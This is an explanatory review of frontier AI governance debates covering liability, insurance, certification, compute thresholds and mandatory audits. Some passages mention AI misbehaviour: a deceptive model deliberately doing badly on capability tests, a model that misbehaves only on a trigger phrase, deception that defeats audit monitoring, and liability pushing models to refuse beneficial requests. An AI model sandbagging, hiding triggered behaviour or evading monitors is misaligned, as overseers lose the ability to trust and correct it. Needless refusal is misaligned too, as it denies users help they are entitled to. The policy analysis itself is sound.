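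Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil admits that plaintiffs could seldom prove either in AI cases. The award in his clinical-trial example is also 200 times the compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they can't remove a constitutional limit.

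Critics also ask how a jury could estimate a 0.2% chance. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk assumes some estimate, and that a jury will at least have seen how the system failed. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers licensing, but his proposal depends on the exact figure more than most rules do. If the jury estimated 0.02% instead, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. A regulator deciding whether to require a test could often use a rougher estimate.

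In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his work, Weil wrote that most objections came from people who doubted either catastrophic risk or the politics of his plan. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, has different objections. He considers the catastrophic risks serious but still rejects strict liability.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and the required coverage would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. It would give insurers something close to a licensing power, although they would decide by price and would lose money if they were wrong.

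Insurance would make the developer pay something as soon as it deployed the model, and it would give a say to an insurer less enthusiastic about the product. But insurers have limits too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of. In the $10 trillion example, a $20 billion policy would have an expected payout of $2 million, so even a perfectly calculated premium would reflect very little of the $1 billion expected loss. The developer in that example could already pay $20 billion from its own assets. Compulsory cover would add more for a developer too small to pay that much.

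Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that insurers typically insist on a liability cap. They also reported doubts about how well insurers monitor their customers, and about whether anyone can insure a risk of such uncertain size.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for capping liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what American nuclear operators could owe and required them to insure themselves up to that limit. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for frontier developers. Liability for certain catastrophic events would be strict and capped, and victims could sue only the developer. In response to the concern that a cap would make developers careless, the paper points out that bankruptcy already limits what they pay.

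Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because developers would stop bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. He argues that regulators could make up for the weaker safety incentive in nuclear power because engineers know how to make reactors safe, but that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

The comparison with bankruptcy holds only if the ceiling is near the developer's assets. A $20 billion ceiling would cut the expected cost to the $500 billion developer from $50 million to $2 million. The same ceiling would not change the expected cost to a start-up with $5 billion.

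Weil attributed the nuclear idea to van der Merwe and colleagues, but their article mentions Price-Anderson only as an example of how legislators can modify liability. They and Weil disagree more clearly about strict liability.

### Strict liability or negligence

Van der Merwe and colleagues argued that negligence law already applies to frontier developers. In one hypothetical case, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue over inadequate containment. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, so even voluntary standards can affect the outcome. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the same point, and adds that American courts ask what practice would have been reasonable, which may be more than companies commonly do.

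Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a longer defence of negligence liability, which covers harms that other kinds of liability do not easily cover, such as the theft of a model or its careless use inside the company. He would also make negligence easier to prove. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence.

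His view is apparently in the minority. Ramakrishnan thinks that scholars who would replace negligence with strict liability or a hybrid significantly outnumber those who would keep it, though he gives no count and says that most of their proposals predate sophisticated general-purpose models. An objection to strict liability may therefore have less expert support than the quality of his argument suggests. But a scholar who recommended strict liability for self-driving cars might not recommend it for a model with millions of uses.

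Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree most directly about benefits that developers don't get paid for. Suppose answering a coding question earns a developer $1 and benefits society by $10 in total, but carries an expected $2 of harm because a few users will misuse the code. Society gains a net $8. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 by answering, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if answering was reasonable, so it would let the model answer.

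In 2024 Weil proposed that the government subsidise the benefits and leave developers to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replied to him two years later that a general subsidy doesn't help, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. A payment of more than $1 for each answer that deserved it would work, but officials would have to identify those answers, and Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could run such a scheme or that Congress would enact it.

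Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether developers can reduce the danger without losing much of the benefit. Weil expects that they often can, in which case strict liability would mostly push them to adopt better safeguards. If a safeguard could distinguish a criminal's request from a student's, the developer in the example could refuse the criminal and still help the student. Ramakrishnan expects developers to respond to strict liability by making models too cautious. Better evidence about safeguards could change either man's mind, and the answer may differ between coding help and pathogen design.

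Ramakrishnan objected even to a version of strict liability that would apply only to the most dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether one that can find flaws in sophisticated code does, and defenders need that ability too. He thought courts would end up drawing the line by weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already does more openly.

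The two rules also create different incentives when a harm would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, in which case it would owe nothing.

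The same reasoning applies to the developer with $500 billion. Suppose a $40 million precaution would halve the 1-in-10,000 risk. Under strict liability, it would save the developer $25 million in expected payments, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, it would save the full $50 million if a jury would then find the developer careful. But the developer wouldn't spend $200 million on a precaution under either rule. Negligence reduces but doesn't eliminate the problem of harms larger than the firm, and Weil's near-miss damages could make up some of the difference under both.

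Weil's best argument against a negligence standard is that it gives companies little reason to look for new precautions, because a court can't easily blame a developer for failing to use a method that doesn't exist yet. Under strict liability, a developer that discovered a better safeguard would save money on every accident it prevented. Weil wrote that van der Merwe and colleagues had conceded that only strict liability creates this incentive. In fact, they wrote that strict liability would give "especially clear" incentives to go beyond regulation, and that negligence can encourage this too.

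### Why some scholars want safety rules first

Van der Merwe and colleagues said they would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts produce few precedents. Liability also depends on developers judging their own risks sensibly. If ten companies estimate the danger of a similar model, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release it, and its estimate is also the most likely to be too low. A safety rule would bind that company regardless of its estimate.

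Weil accepted much of this. He wants legislators to settle the liability rules in advance, because developers respond to the payments they expect as well as those courts have already ordered. He also wants some direct regulation, including of open models. If a Chinese company learned from one of Meta's open models, and OpenAI then rushed out a harmful system to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay. Weil and his critics both want a mixture, but Weil would rely mainly on liability and add rules where it falls short, and his critics would do the reverse.

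He thinks developers are better placed than regulators to find new safety methods, while they think developers will underestimate the danger. Both could be right. An agency could require tests that everyone already understands, and liability could reward developers for inventing better ones.

In 2026 Ramakrishnan shared a concern of participants in the 2023 workshop, that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society depends on them to discover. Weil's near-miss damages could make this worse, since an internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% might add $2 billion to an award. Legislators could respond by increasing damages against companies that fail to investigate, or by making executives personally liable if they did not hire independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan thought such changes worth considering but probably inadequate.

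He also worried that, after a disaster but before the court's judgment, a developer that expected to go bankrupt would have little to lose by racing to release a more profitable and more dangerous model. He concluded that developers should have a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, and that independent parties should have the power to check that they do.

Ramakrishnan was more cautious about regulation in September 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that command-and-control rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. His 2026 article argues that relying mainly on liability becomes harder to defend as those capabilities emerge. A company could accurately cite him against strict liability, but not against both strict liability and mandatory safety rules.

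### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify whether frontier developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join. If a customer misused a certified developer's model, victims could not sue the developer under tort law. For example, if an attacker used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the attacker, who probably couldn't pay, but not the developer. The protection would not cover harm from a malfunction.

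Ball thinks tort law is reasonably suited to many harms that people and businesses will cause with AI, but less suited to governing how companies develop frontier models. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He also says roughly half of tort compensation reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs, compared with an estimated 85% under a federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. He blames uncertain liability for a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others struggled to get cover. These examples show that liability can be expensive and erratic, but they don't show whether it makes companies safer.

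His alternative to the courts is competition between certifiers. The government could authorise several, each with its own standards and ways of checking compliance, and the proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be the most lenient. But developers would choose whether to join, so those with the least interest in safety could stay out and accept the risk of being sued.

Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned a year earlier that when a legal shield depends on meeting a standard, a developer that has met it has less reason to do more, and safety practices may stop improving while they are still primitive. Ball's proposal depends on certifiers raising their standards as fast as the threat of lawsuits would have. Nobody could know in advance whether they would, and Ball describes his aim as putting different approaches into competition.

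Ramakrishnan says some people in the AI industry want developers to escape liability for misuse altogether. He calls that position indefensible, though he thinks courts may need to limit the duty carefully. Ball would give developers the protection only if they accepted outside checks, so his proposal doesn't support companies that want it without certification. The two also agree on a good deal, and in July 2025 they jointly argued that a chief task of frontier AI regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

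## The published arguments for and against compute thresholds

Any law that makes frontier developers investigate their risks has to specify which developers or models it covers, and so far the usual test has been training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Scholars disagree about whether compute is a sensible test, partly because they disagree about what should happen to a model that exceeds the threshold.

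### Why regulators count computation

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* while working at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a pattern called a scaling law. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they fail in wide use. Because these correlations are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

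The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can learn early how much compute a model will use. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 40,000 of them for about 13 weeks. Companies plan such expensive runs in advance and can estimate the total before they start. A regulator can therefore demand better security before there is a dangerous model to steal. The data centre operator renting out the chips could also confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

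Few firms can afford training runs this large. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of the chips at about $70 million for 10^26 operations and $7 million for 10^25, not counting staff or experiments, so a high threshold would exempt universities and most start-ups. Compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores. A developer might train its model to do badly on a hacking test without weakening it in other ways, but if it cuts compute and keeps the same methods, it gets a weaker model.

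Outside verification is still mostly theoretical. Ansari (2026) pointed out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the UK and the US had all relied on companies' self-reported figures.

Because compute is a crude proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter. Developers whose models exceed the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A developer might have to protect the model against theft in the meantime, but could relax those precautions if the tests found nothing worrying. The EU's law works roughly this way, since a developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations can try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

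Models larger than any before also warrant the closest scrutiny, because new abilities may appear suddenly as compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show gradual progress. But if a model can suddenly do something dangerous, the harm to a victim is much the same either way.

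### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, and Cohere referred readers of its policy paper on thresholds to her essay. The essay and the policy paper therefore shouldn't count as two separate objections, and the seven participants in the OECD consultation who recommended her essay were recommending work from inside a company. Her arguments can still be judged on their merits, and she thanked Heim, among others, for commenting on her drafts.

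Hooker showed that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best small models' average score roughly doubled in two years, from 38.59% to 77.15%. She attributed such gains to better data and training methods.

This is good evidence that efficiency improves, but weaker evidence against using compute to find the most capable models at a given time. A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train if the developer uses a great deal of data. She also compares newer small models with older large ones. Transformer accepted that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but replied that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a reasonable answer in 2024,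 although OpenAI's releases soon made it less convincing.

Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler partly answered this by noting that, in mid-2024, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only models beyond the existing frontier, while 10^25 would also have covered the best existing models. That gives a rough reason for where to set a threshold, but it doesn't show that danger begins there.

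The American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Hooker noted that one model had already exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones, and that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data to less than half of what a model trains on. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether thresholds make sense in biology, where specialised tools need about 1% of the compute that general-purpose models do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports governing AI through compute, also lists dangerous specialised models that need little compute among the approach's limits.

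Part of this dispute is about which harms matter. Hooker wanted governments to give more attention to models already in use, which can produce toxic text or leak private data even at scales far below either threshold. Transformer defended thresholds only as a way to catch dangers that had not yet appeared, such as serious help with a biological weapon, and agreed that thresholds are poorly suited to problems like racial bias.

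### How efficiency moves the line

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later, well below a fixed threshold of 10^26. About five weeks after that, the compute needed would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

That rate is a little faster than some published estimates. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the capability would still need only 1.6 × 10^25 operations after two years.

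Computation also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with threefold efficiency gains each year, this would cut the cost of the $70 million run to about $4 million after two years. A regulator that lowered the threshold to keep covering the same capability would then have to supervise many small developers.

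The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, even as the models below it become more capable. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. That would keep attention on the most advanced models but exempt some models that have the capabilities that originally justified the threshold.

Heim and Koessler thought regulators might not need to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves, because society can adapt. For example, defenders could use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploited them. This argument seems more plausible for hacking than for engineered pathogens, because protecting a population takes longer than patching software. So people who agree about the efficiency figures can still disagree about where to set the threshold next.

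Even some firm supporters accept that thresholds need frequent revision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the ability to pause AI development worldwide, recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly.

### Capability gained outside the main training run

A developer can also avoid a compute threshold without waiting for better algorithms, by using distillation to train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the student could be nearly as capable as the teacher while staying under 10^25 operations. The EU could still cover the student, because its law also lets regulators classify models by benchmarks and other technical indicators. A rule based only on compute would miss the student unless the count included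 the teacher's training.

Post-training, the training that follows the main run, has also become more important. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the total. A few months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that relied much more heavily on post-training.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that new methods let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a model that cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training could be roughly matched for $20 million and $2 million. The group concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it outperformed that model on many useful tasks.

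Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was more capable, so a threshold set just below GPT-4.5 could have excluded it. This is the strongest evidence in the debate that a compute filter can miss the model that most needs testing. The estimates are rough because OpenAI hadn't published the totals. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the compute budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

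Developers and customers also use compute to run a model, a step known as inference. Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they have longer to work. *Beyond Training* compared existing threshold rules and found none that attached a duty to inference compute. Transformer suggested that lawmakers could count it too. But inference happens mostly after release and varies with each request, so a rule that counted it would lose much of the advantage of having a figure early. *Beyond Training* still considers compute a useful pre-screen at the training stage.

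### Capability thresholds

The most direct alternative is a capability threshold, such as a rule requiring strong safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, however its developer trained it. Experts in the thresholds survey much preferred capability thresholds to compute thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls.

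A threshold based on capability is difficult to apply because somebody has to test for the capability first. Heim and Koessler pointed out that small changes in a question can greatly change a model's answer, and that a failed attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A company could choose convenient tests, and a deceptive model might deliberately do badly. Regulators also can't test a model before its training has begun.

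Testing every model would also be expensive. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $1 billion, while testing the ten largest would cost $10 million. Transformer argued on similar grounds that replacing compute thresholds with direct tests would ruin many start-ups. A regulator could avoid some of this cost, however, by starting with a cheap, less thorough test.

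Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about how far certified developers should escape liability, but in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) they warned that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This is a serious objection to using capability as the only trigger for regulation. It is much weaker if the law already requires the developer to test, because the developer then can't escape regulation by not looking.

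Hooker proposed a less demanding measure. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index combining compute with measures of performance and of particular risks. She compared this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income and so rises with wages. A relative threshold would guarantee the regulator a manageable number of models, but it would select some even if none were dangerous and miss some dangerous ones if there were many. Developers also couldn't know before training whether their models would be selected.

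### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would put the duties on large developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They compare this to bank regulation, since banks' products change quickly and depend on how well the whole firm manages its risks.

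One attraction is that legislators would not have to define training compute, which means deciding whether to count work repeated after a training run fails and restarts, or compute used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought these questions could be answered, but that different states might answer them differently and companies would look for the most convenient answers.

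Entity-based regulation can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage the systems that keep a company's models safe, or a developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. A law could also use compute as the trigger and then impose duties that cover these activities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this hybrid a sensible intermediate step. They therefore object partly to the compute trigger and partly to how narrowly most compute-based laws define the duties that follow.

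The GPT-5 case supports their argument about the trigger. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run got smaller. A $1 billion spending threshold would have covered the company in both years.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

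Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted that they did not have "any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier, which may come from smaller developers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that frontier capabilities were likely to become widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. A spending threshold would exempt a small company that released such a model, even if the model could do what had worried regulators a year earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought large developers would still need their own rules then, since the newest capabilities would probably appear at those companies first.

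### A test of danger or a filter

Nearly all these writers reject compute as the sole test of whether a model is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends a role for compute but opposes using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler agree, and so does Hooker, who would keep compute as one measure in her index. Experts from both camps would therefore agree with a company that objected to a ban on every model above 10^26 operations. The objection would not apply to a law that only required the developer to report the model and test it.

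Some of Hooker's points apply mainly when compute is used as the final measure of a model's risk. She noted, for example, that two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. That would be a serious flaw in a law that banned both, but if the threshold only selected models for testing, both would be tested and the tests could tell them apart.

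Her point about small, capable models is also an objection to the filter, because a regulator may never test a dangerous model that falls below the line. How much this matters depends on how many such models there are and whether other parts of the law would cover them. Heim and Koessler accept that the threshold will miss some models because compute can be measured early and cheaply, and they would add other measures as the link between compute and capability weakens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, and uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

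Ball and Ramakrishnan are the most useful comparison for a large developer that objects even to the filter. They share its doubts about compute, but their alternative would still cover any company that spends enough, however it trains its models. A large developer could consistently cite them against a compute threshold if it accepted a spending threshold. If it rejected both, their paper would support its criticism of compute as a measure but not its wish to be exempt from the law.

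## The published arguments for and against mandatory audits

Almost every specialist in the 2023 survey wanted labs to commission outside audits. But a lab that commissions an audit still chooses the auditor and the questions, and it can hire someone else next time. A law that makes audits mandatory has to take away some of those choices, and experts largely stop agreeing at that point.

The fullest current proposal for auditing frontier developers is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 48 authors. Outside experts would use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The paper argues that nearly every developer needs to take part. Audits cost money, so careless developers would gain an advantage if only careful ones paid for them. An accident at one careless company could also damage the whole industry. Customers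 may insist on audits, but that puts little pressure on a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products.

Mandatory audits could also make auditors more willing to report harsh findings. Evaluators now depend on developers' goodwill to see new models, so they may soften their criticism for fear of losing access to the next one. If audits were required, a developer could not threaten to refuse to be audited, although it might still choose a friendlier auditor.

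The paper recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI services, especially for health and defence, but it does not recommend a general mandate. It describes a wider mandate as a hedge in case market pressure is too weak, and warns that such a mandate could burden innovators without making anyone much safer. An expert could therefore accept most of the proposal and still oppose an audit bill.

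None of the 48 authors lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. Eleven list an AI evaluation organisation (AVERI, METR, Apollo Research or Transluce), two list the AI Underwriting Company, and one lists UL Solutions, a product-testing company. A mandate would probably bring these organisations work. According to a note on the first page, authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. They include Dean Ball, Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, so rigorous outside assessment appeals to people who disagree about liability, but the list doesn't show how many of them want it to be compulsory.

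### What auditors should examine

An auditor could examine a model, a company's safety policy or the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours the whole company, because an accurate audit of one part can still miss the danger. A public chatbot might pass every test while staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The developer might connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit. Or the public service might be secure while the servers that store the model's weights are easy to break into. Auditors would therefore also look at how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware, since gaps in the records might point to an undisclosed training run.

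Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits across industries from food to finance and stressed precision instead, because auditors with vague instructions produce findings that are hard to enforce. They would replace "Is there bias?" with a question such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. An instruction to audit a whole company's safety seems to be the kind of vague instruction they warn about. The two views are compatible if specialists answer narrow questions and a lead auditor combines the answers, as the 2026 paper suggests. There is no standard method for combining them yet, and that paper calls for research on one.

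Auditing a company against its own policy, as Illinois does, avoids that difficulty but depends on what the policy promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most policies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. An auditor checking a company that "may consider" a pause can confirm little more than whether the company considered one.

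The scores describe companies' documents, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and two of them helped write the 2026 audit proposal, so the two papers are not wholly independent. The researchers found that companies could score higher, and that one adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54%. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Regular compliance audits would strengthen that incentive unless someone other than the developer set a minimum standard.

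### Whether the standards are ready

*Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. Test results can also be unreliable, because questions from published tests can leak into a model's training data, and the number of faults a team finds by attacking a model depends on the team's skill.

Auditors who lack clear criteria, or training in how to apply them, may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A developer might then fail an audit that it would have passed with a different auditor, which seems unfair if the law penalizes failure.

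Supporters of early audits reply that auditing helps produce standards. Raji and colleagues give the example of Gender Shades, an outside audit of facial analysis software that directly informed an industry standard. Legislators could also write lasting goals into the law and let an expert body revise the tests. Audit criteria can also be too detailed. One study found that more rule-based standards in Belgium reduced auditing errors, but other research suggests that very detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

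This dispute is about timing. Someone who opposes mandatory audits only because the standards are immature should support a mandate once the standards improve, and should want people to work on them now. A developer can make this objection more believable by joining trial audits.

### How much auditors should see

The deepest technical disagreement is about how much access auditors need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds. With black-box access, auditors can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets auditors inspect the weights and the activity inside the model, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and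 tested the model, including code, training data and internal results.

A model can receive so many possible inputs that a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular phrase, the auditor would miss the problem unless they happened to try that phrase. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. They can also give the model a little extra training, which may bring out a dangerous ability it does not normally show. A developer that knows the black-box tests in advance can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

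*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs, arguing that such access works for any kind of model, shows how the system actually behaves, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who also consider black-box tests useful and would add deeper access when more scrutiny is needed. They leave open which developers need more scrutiny, a question *Frontier AI Auditing* answers with four levels of assurance. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

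| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a system, and some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, extensive safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the areas they sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
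| 3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026.

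At these prices, if level 1 audits satisfied the Massachusetts proposal, three a year would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, or 0.18% to 0.36% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The developer would also have to pay for its own staff time. Cost is therefore a weak objection to light audits of the largest developers, though a start-up might find them hard to afford.

A complaint about frequency is stronger. A level 2 audit takes months, so a company audited every four months might always be under audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine new models when a developer releases them, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. A company could cite this proposal against the Massachusetts schedule, but the proposal also supports continuous monitoring, which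 is more intrusive.

Developers also worry that deeper access would let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the company's own servers without copying the weights, or having them work at a secure site under legal penalties for leaks. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they compared gave auditors some access to confidential information, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason to refuse. The practical difficulty of providing secure access is a stronger objection. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for evaluations that protect both sides, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

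Google opposed direct access to source code while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. An expert who values black-box tests as a minimum would not agree that there is always a better option than source code access.

### Who accredits auditors, and who oversees them

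The pool of auditors is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full-time. It considers broad coverage at the lower levels likely achievable, but warns that too wide a mandate would encourage firms to churn out poor audits.

Raji and colleagues would prefer auditors to be accredited by a professional body rather than licensed by the government. Licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service, and most of the studies they cite, including ones on accountants and dentists, found that it had little effect on quality. They would accredit public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, because such outsiders uncovered some of the worst failures of automated systems. The 2026 proposal describes a more specialised profession, with a basic certificate and extra endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. The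 two probably differ because they address different harms. A journalist can show that a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, but few people can safely test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

Both papers propose a board to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from it and feared losing a lucrative client. The AI board would be a non-profit that sets standards, inspects auditors' work, fines them and withdraws accreditation. The government would approve its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its seats. Such a board might not end conflicts of interest, since financial auditing still struggles with them more than twenty years after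 the reform.

Government inspectors could do the audits themselves, as they do in American nursing homes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that most governments can't hire and keep enough experts. Raji and colleagues also thought a fully public system unlikely in the near term. But the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing* weaken its argument about hiring, because they give the UK AI Security Institute over 100 technical staff, and METR and Apollo Research at most about 70 employees combined.

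The paper's other reason, that one institution should not hold too much power over AI, would still apply if governments had plenty of experts. People who think private firms should not perform a public duty would still disagree, so this part of the dispute is about principle.

### Who pays them

In nine of the 13 audit systems that Raji and colleagues compared, including those for children's products and financial statements, the audited organisation chooses and pays its auditor. A developer that wants to hire its own auditor is therefore asking for the usual arrangement.

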